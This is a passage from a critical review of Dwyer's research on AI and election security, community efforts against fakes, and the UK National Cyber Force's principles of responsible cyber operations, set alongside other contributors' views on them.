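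Dwyer and Brough conclude that individual experts lack the breadth of knowledge and the confidence to identify new convergences alone. This is plausible, but the interview method may also have limited their answers. An hour leaves little time to think of new convergences, and the researchers say that people find such abstract questions difficult without a structured forecasting exercise. Some experts may also have sensibly chosen not to speculate. Two cited the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a language model while the interviews were under way, as an example of how hard prediction is.

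The main explanation Dwyer and his co-authors give is that technology alone does not settle what happens. They use the term "technology ecologies" for the mix of technical systems, politics, markets and everyday habits that determines how people use an invention. The experts emphasised these influences, but they spoke of "stacks" and "layers". The researchers supplied the word "ecology", which Dwyer had used since his thesis, so the study supports his wider theory less strongly than the matching vocabulary suggests.

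If a technology's security effects depend on who uses it and for what, officials will learn little by studying it in the laboratory. Dwyer and Brough therefore advise the government to concentrate on technologies close to deployment and to consult a long-standing group of experts from universities, industry and government. They also recommend basic security measures and more money for defensive AI.

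Officials who look only at products near release may understand the risks better but have less chance to reduce them. The authors want companies to make products "secure by design", which means dealing with security while the design can still change. One of their experts warned that start-ups leave security until later and then struggle to add it after several years.

### Elections and community fakes

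Dwyer had already written about AI and security in his study for IE University. *Enabling Secure Democratic Ecosystems Through AI* (Dwyer and Radu, 2024) looks at how AI could protect elections and parliaments, with India and the United States as cases. Dwyer wrote it with Roxana Radu, a researcher at the University of Oxford. They reviewed existing evidence and proposed uses for AI, but did not test any of them.

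They found broad agreement that AI-generated content had not significantly changed the results of elections between January and September 2024. They also saw no conclusive evidence that states were using AI to improve their hacking beyond writing phishing messages. They therefore thought that democracies had time to build defences. Political parties could use machine learning to spot suspicious email, and officials could use matching software to find duplicate entries on electoral rolls. Image recognition could help verify signatures on postal ballots or check the paper records from India's voting machines. The machines themselves are too limited to run AI security software.

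Some of these proposals are in tension with *Friend or Foe?*, where Dwyer warned that automated checks can treat unusual lives as suspicious. Dwyer and Radu acknowledge this danger, saying that AI in voter registration could deprive people of their vote if they have no way to question it. They recommend using such tools selectively and only after consultation. They also cite the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed computers in 2024 as a warning that defensive software brings its own risks. Readers should know that Microsoft, which supported the project, sells AI security products of the general kind that Dwyer and Radu call a "bedrock" of protection, though this doesn't make their advice wrong.

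Dwyer's most recent project in this area, "Fake in the Community", returns to community research. The University of Manchester's *First SALIENT Devolved Funding Call projects have been announced* (2025) lists it among seven projects funded by SALIENT, a research hub concerned with resilience. The team plans to design tools with local people to counter "cheap fakes" that erode trust in their online spaces. The term usually means misleading media made with simple editing, but Coles-Kemp, writing in Royal Holloway's departmental review, describes the subject as AI-generated fakes. She names herself, Dwyer and Danilo Francati as the grant holders, and notes that Francati has since left the department. The team does not appear to have published any findings yet.

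## The National Cyber Force and responsible cyber operations

Most of Dwyer's policy writing on state hacking concerns the National Cyber Force (NCF). Since 2021 he has argued that the force has more tasks than it can handle and that the government should explain more of what it does. But his view of how Britain organises this work has softened. In 2021 he and three co-authors wanted ministers to set clear priorities from the centre of government, whereas by 2026 he was defending the untidy British habit of compromise as an advantage.

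### A force with too many jobs

The NCF draws its staff from GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency), the Ministry of Defence, the Secret Intelligence Service and the government's defence laboratory. It took over from a joint programme that GCHQ and the ministry had reportedly run since 2014. The two had a history of arguing over who had authority for particular operations. In their 2021 report, Devanny and colleagues worried that bargaining between them would decide what the new force did, especially as the ministry was going to contribute more of the money.

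The government wanted the force to act against terrorists, serious criminals and hostile states, and to support the armed forces. It planned to give the force 3,000 staff by 2030, still only half the size of US Cyber Command in 2021. The authors concluded that the NCF could not do all these jobs equally well.

They recommended that most of the National Cyber Force's work should be "counter-cyber", meaning persistent, low-level operations against the systems that hostile states and criminal groups use for hacking. The force would also support military operations. They advised against attacking other countries' critical infrastructure, partly because threatening civilian systems to pressure a government could harm the people who depend on them. They also argued that everyone in the force needs some "ethical literacy", because an operation can be lawful and still be wrong.

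Their other recommendations mostly concerned who is in charge. They wanted a senior minister to lead the group of ministers responsible for cyber policy, and a deputy National Security Adviser to work only on cyber policy. They argued that a department's share of the budget should not entitle it to the same share of control. They also asked for an audit of the government's cyber workforce and careful planning of the NCF's move to northern England, where they feared a "Potemkin office" that ministers would visit but few staff would use. The NCF later chose Samlesbury in Lancashire. They wanted Britain to be open with other countries about the force's purpose and to show by its conduct that it follows international law.

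Throughout, the authors treated offensive operations as secondary to protecting Britain's own systems. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the National Cyber Security Centre, agreed in his foreword.

The advice on missions is the most useful part of the report because it identifies what the NCF should do less of. It also resembles the American policy of "persistent engagement", in which US Cyber Command constantly confronts adversaries, often in networks abroad. The report warns that the American policy may strain international law and worry allies, but does not fully explain how persistent British operations would avoid these problems.

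They had also asked for continuous checks on whether the NCF was effective, perhaps by the National Audit Office and the Prime Minister's Implementation Unit, with oversight from Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee. Four years later an MP asked Dwyer whether this was happening. According to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Oral evidence* (2025), he replied that he could not see where the NCF fitted into the government's arrangements. The foreign and defence secretaries can both authorise operations, but work with the National Crime Agency also involves the home secretary, and it was unclear who coordinated them. Tim Stevens, giving evidence with him, thought there was plenty of scrutiny inside government but too little in public, and that the Intelligence and Security Committee had not been working well.

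Dwyer also told the committee that 3,000 people was a fairly small number, since it had to include administrators, people who check operations and people who develop ways into other systems. He didn't think hacking was always the right response. When a peer asked about North Korea's reported theft of $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency, he doubted that a cyber operation would be much use.

### The missing "democratic" part

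From 2021 the government described Britain as a "responsible, democratic cyber power", partly to distinguish British operations from those of Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Devanny and Dwyer (2023), in *From Cyber Security to Cyber Power*, point out that the national strategies of 2009, 2011 and 2016 used "cyber security" as their main concept. They argue that the change to "cyber power" in the 2022 strategy was deliberate and aimed at the wider world.

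They think the new concept could help a government coordinate its work on security, prosperity and influence abroad, but people can interpret it in several ways and carry it out in even more. Their main advice is therefore to decide what matters most, such as a resilient and competitive technology sector at home or the threat from rival states. This extends the 2021 argument about the NCF's priorities to all of British cyber strategy.

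Dwyer had already tried to find out what the phrase meant to other people. In May 2022 he led a workshop for about 36 participants at CyCon, a conference on cyber conflict in Estonia. They first wrote down what they thought cyber power was. Security and promoting a state's values came up most often. Each participant then used three stickers to vote for the most important ideas. Collecting intelligence and conducting operations against other states now reached the top five, while values dropped out. Finally, they advised three invented countries with few cyber capabilities, mostly recommending that they develop their technology sectors, train people and find partners.

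In *Crafting a democratic and responsible cyber power?*, Dwyer (2022) concluded that the meaning of cyber power depends heavily on who uses the term and why. Participants discussed responsibility at length but said almost nothing about democracy. He inferred that they saw no necessary link between the two, and noted that some parts of cyber power could support authoritarian government.

The workshop lasted one afternoon and its audience was mainly current and former state employees, so it can't establish what people in general think. But it had opened with a talk by Devanny on the British phrase, and the participants gave the word "democratic" little attention even though they had just heard it. In March 2025 Dwyer told Parliament that the word had also slowly fallen out of official use. "Responsible" had survived because it matched the language of United Nations discussions.

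He regrets the loss, although he thinks the government never meant much by the word. In *Reflecting on Cyber Power*, a commentary he wrote for RUSI soon after Labour took office in 2024, he calls cyber power "unequivocally an elitist rendering of national power". The government had promised to involve the whole of society, but in his view a few well-connected people set the priorities. He suggests paying more attention to problems that citizens face, such as online fraud, which he was studying with a community group in North East England. He adds that the language of power puts off many of the poorer countries that Britain wants to persuade.

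Better policy on fraud might well earn the government some trust, but it would not give the public a say over a secret hacking force, and Dwyer does not explain what would. The greater scrutiny he and his co-authors asked for in 2021 is a more direct answer, though he considers oversight alone too narrow an idea of democracy.

It is also somewhat unclear what "responsible" commits Britain to, because its promise to obey the law depends on its own interpretation of that law. In 2022 Dwyer and Martin wrote about the government's latest legal position in *A Frontier Without Direction?*, an article for Lawfare. Britain holds that international law contains no rule against violating another state's sovereignty in cyberspace beyond the existing ban on intervening in its affairs. Pia Hüsch explains in RUSI's *Evaluating the National Cyber Force’s ‘Responsible Cyber Power in Practice’* that many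 states disagree, and that Britain's reading leaves it freer to operate than theirs would.

### Accountable, precise and calibrated

On 4 April 2023, the National Cyber Force (NCF) published its own account of responsibility, *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice*, in which it commits itself to three principles. "Accountable" operations follow domestic and international law, ethical standards and national values. Ministers approve them, and judges and Parliament oversee them. "Precise" operations hit a chosen target at a chosen time, which requires detailed knowledge of the systems involved. The force assesses the likely impact of "calibrated" operations, including the risk of escalating a conflict, and can adjust them as circumstances change.

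These principles are harder to apply than to state. An article from the Irregular Warfare Initiative, a website on conflict, notes that it is unclear how the force should calibrate an operation to make it proportionate. The NCF also says it designs capabilities that it can predict and control. Dwyer's NotPetya research gives a reason for caution about this claim, since the malware's damage depended partly on surroundings that the attackers did not control. The NCF studies a target's systems before and during an operation, which should reduce the problem. Dwyer's writing on the NCF does not draw on his malware research, which would have strengthened it.

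The same document sets out the "doctrine of cognitive effect". A criminal gang may replace a server that the NCF destroys, but if the server becomes unreliable over several weeks, the gang's members may stop trusting their data, their equipment and perhaps one another. The force usually keeps its part secret, since adversaries who don't know why things are going wrong may become more confused. It accepts that the results are hard to measure, because staff can tell whether a machine has stopped working but can't as easily tell whether this prevented an adversary from doing what it intended.

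Rory Cormac, writing in the RUSI collection of responses, compares the idea with British covert action in the early Cold War, when Clement Attlee spoke of "pinprick" operations. Erica Lonergan is more critical. She says the doctrine depends on "untested and underspecified assumptions" about how cyber operations change behaviour, and identifies a conflict between keeping an operation deniable and using it to send an adversary a clear message.

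The best public case for the doctrine is Operation Cronos, a British-led operation against the ransomware group LockBit. In the 2026 collection edited by MacColl and colleagues, Monica Kello and Richard Harknett show how the operation combined technical disruption with efforts to damage relations and trust within the group. But Cronos was led by the National Crime Agency, which talks openly about its successes, so the case is good evidence that publicised operations can undermine trust but weaker evidence that the NCF's usually secret ones can.

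### Why a fudge can be productive

Dwyer's fullest recent statement is "Balancing Responsible Cyber Operations", his part of the three-author conclusion to the same collection. He criticises the NCF in places, but the force funded the volume and offered its staff the chance to contribute. The disclaimer says that the authors' views do not reflect those of the NCF or RUSI.

Dwyer begins with money, arguing that Britain, as a "middle power", has to divide limited resources among many aims and that American ideas about cyber operations may not suit it. In the opening chapter, Neil Ashdown calls Britain's own approach a classic British "fudge", an arrangement that rests on compromise and leaves some questions of principle unsettled. Dwyer traces it to tight budgets (especially after 2008), a shortage of skilled people and a political culture that favours compromise.

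Dwyer thinks this has been good for British cyber operations. No single institution could afford to build everything itself, so intelligence and defence staff had to work together and experiment. They also had to show ministers practical results, which discouraged grand strategy. As a result, the British tend to think about how a cyber operation can support other activities, and are less inclined to treat it as a separate kind of war. He admits that the arrangement frustrates people who want clear doctrine and clear boundaries between organisations.

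In 2021 Dwyer was one of those people, at least on priorities. The two positions are compatible, because departments can cooperate flexibly once ministers have set priorities. But he does not discuss the change, and he gives little evidence that the fudge works. So few British operations are public that nobody outside government can compare their results with those of a tidier system. Some of what he praises may also be a way of coping with a small budget.

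He then argues that the fudge has left the NCF with a very wide remit, and asks whether it should concentrate on ransomware, hostile states or something else. Without public evidence to the contrary, he finds it hard to imagine the force sustaining operations in a war while also dealing with cybercrime. In 2026, he suggests looking beyond the NCF to other bodies that can produce cyber effects, as the National Crime Agency did with Cronos, and possibly to private companies.

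### More actors and more automation

Conrad Prince, a former deputy head of GCHQ, agrees that the NCF can't do everything. In his part of the conclusion, he proposes making it a centre of expertise that helps other parts of government run their own operations. He is also keener than Dwyer on private firms. He says Britain needs to deal with the problem of scale as soon as possible, and that this may mean "pushing some boundaries".

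Hüsch and Charles Coventry examine how this could work. They think the most plausible method is a tightly limited warrant allowing a company to do something for the state that would otherwise be illegal. They warn that it raises difficult questions in British and international law.

Dwyer argues that the more actors take part, the greater the risk of operations that are "poorly accountable, imprecise and weakly calibrated". He applies the same point to growing automation, from research and development through to possible deployment. He asks how the NCF could use AI systems responsibly under its principles, and who would answer for effects produced outside the force. He writes that automating cognitive effect "must be carefully managed" because precision and calibration take a lot of work, and that Britain's standing as a responsible actor could otherwise suffer.

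He says nothing else about AI in the essay. He does not call for a ban on automated operations or propose a particular test for them. He also does not use his earlier distinction between a computer's choice and a human decision, although it would help explain who should approve what.

### Whether responsibility is a handicap

Other contributors to the MacColl and colleagues collection disagree about the drawbacks of the three principles. DW, a serving NCF official who writes under initials, imagines three futures for 2035, including one in which cities run on AI and another in which corporations govern much of technology. DW supports responsible operations in general but fears that the present rules will leave Britain "unnecessarily constrained and archaic". DW ends by recommending that the NCF keep "accountable" and "calibrated" but replace "precise" with "proportionate" to the value of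 the target, which would presumably allow wider effects when the target matters enough.

Stefan Soesanto and Wiktoria Gajos describe six types of wartime military cyber campaign, from attacking military equipment to degrading civilian infrastructure, and argue that such campaigns can weaken an enemy's ability to fight, recover and govern. They conclude that Britain's commitment to responsibility may limit how well it could conduct them.

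Charl van der Walt and three co-authors take the opposite view. They compare Britain with Russia and China and find that those states also work under constraints, but theirs are designed to protect deniability and control of the political story. They think Britain's principles look like a weakness only when people apply them to narrow technical questions, and that an open and careful democracy can gain from them in a contest over trust and perception.

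Dwyer finds this convincing. He says some delay is productive because it gives people time to think, keep an operation proportionate and fit it to its target. A country with few resources has particular reason not to waste them on a badly aimed operation. Restraint also helps the NCF keep public consent and shows undecided states that a government can conduct such operations lawfully.

These are good reasons for restraint in peacetime, but weaker ones in a war, when people may die because of a delay. Russia and China also have constraints, but that doesn't show that Britain's do it little harm. Prince seems closer to the truth when he accepts that states with few scruples have more options, but still defends responsibility as what distinguishes Britain from them. Dwyer welcomes Soesanto and Gajos's list of campaign types as a way to organise thinking but does not answer their conclusion about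 wartime.

He does ask the NCF to explain more clearly what accountable, precise and calibrated action involves and what operational benefits it brings. But Emily Goldman, an American strategist at the National Security Agency and the third author of the conclusion, praises the clarity of the British framework and says no other state has explained in operational terms what being a responsible cyber power means. Both can be right, since the NCF has published more than others but given few details of particular operations.

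### Three risks in cognitive effect

Although Dwyer likes the idea of cognitive effect, he sees three risks in relying on it. The first is that the NCF will become too used to methods that work in "competition", the constant rivalry between states that are not at war. Crises and wars move faster, and a campaign that slowly erodes an adversary's confidence may come too late for a commander who needs a system to fail that night. The NCF says that constant operations keep its people ready for a crisis, but this would not help much if they had mainly practised slow campaigns.

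The second risk is that people will assume all cyber operations have a cognitive effect, which Dwyer treats as only one sort of effect. If an operation disables an air defence radar, for instance, the attacking aircraft benefit because the radar is off, whatever the radar crew believe. An organisation that judged every operation by its influence on perception could undervalue such an operation.

His third concern is that Britain says little publicly about cyber operations whose effects go beyond the cognitive. He writes that there have been such effects "from Caracas to Tehran", and refers to the American cyber strategy of March 2026. The National Cyber Force states that destructive operations remain an option where they are the most appropriate solution, but it doesn't explain how it would decide when they are. Dwyer argues that this weakens Britain's claim to lead on responsible behaviour,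 and he wants Britain to explain how responsible operations would work in competition, crisis and conflict.

This is his strongest criticism, because destructive operations are the most likely to hurt civilians. It also applies to his own essay. In 2021 he and his co-authors advised the NCF to avoid other countries' critical infrastructure, but in 2026 he does not say whether that advice should still hold in a war.
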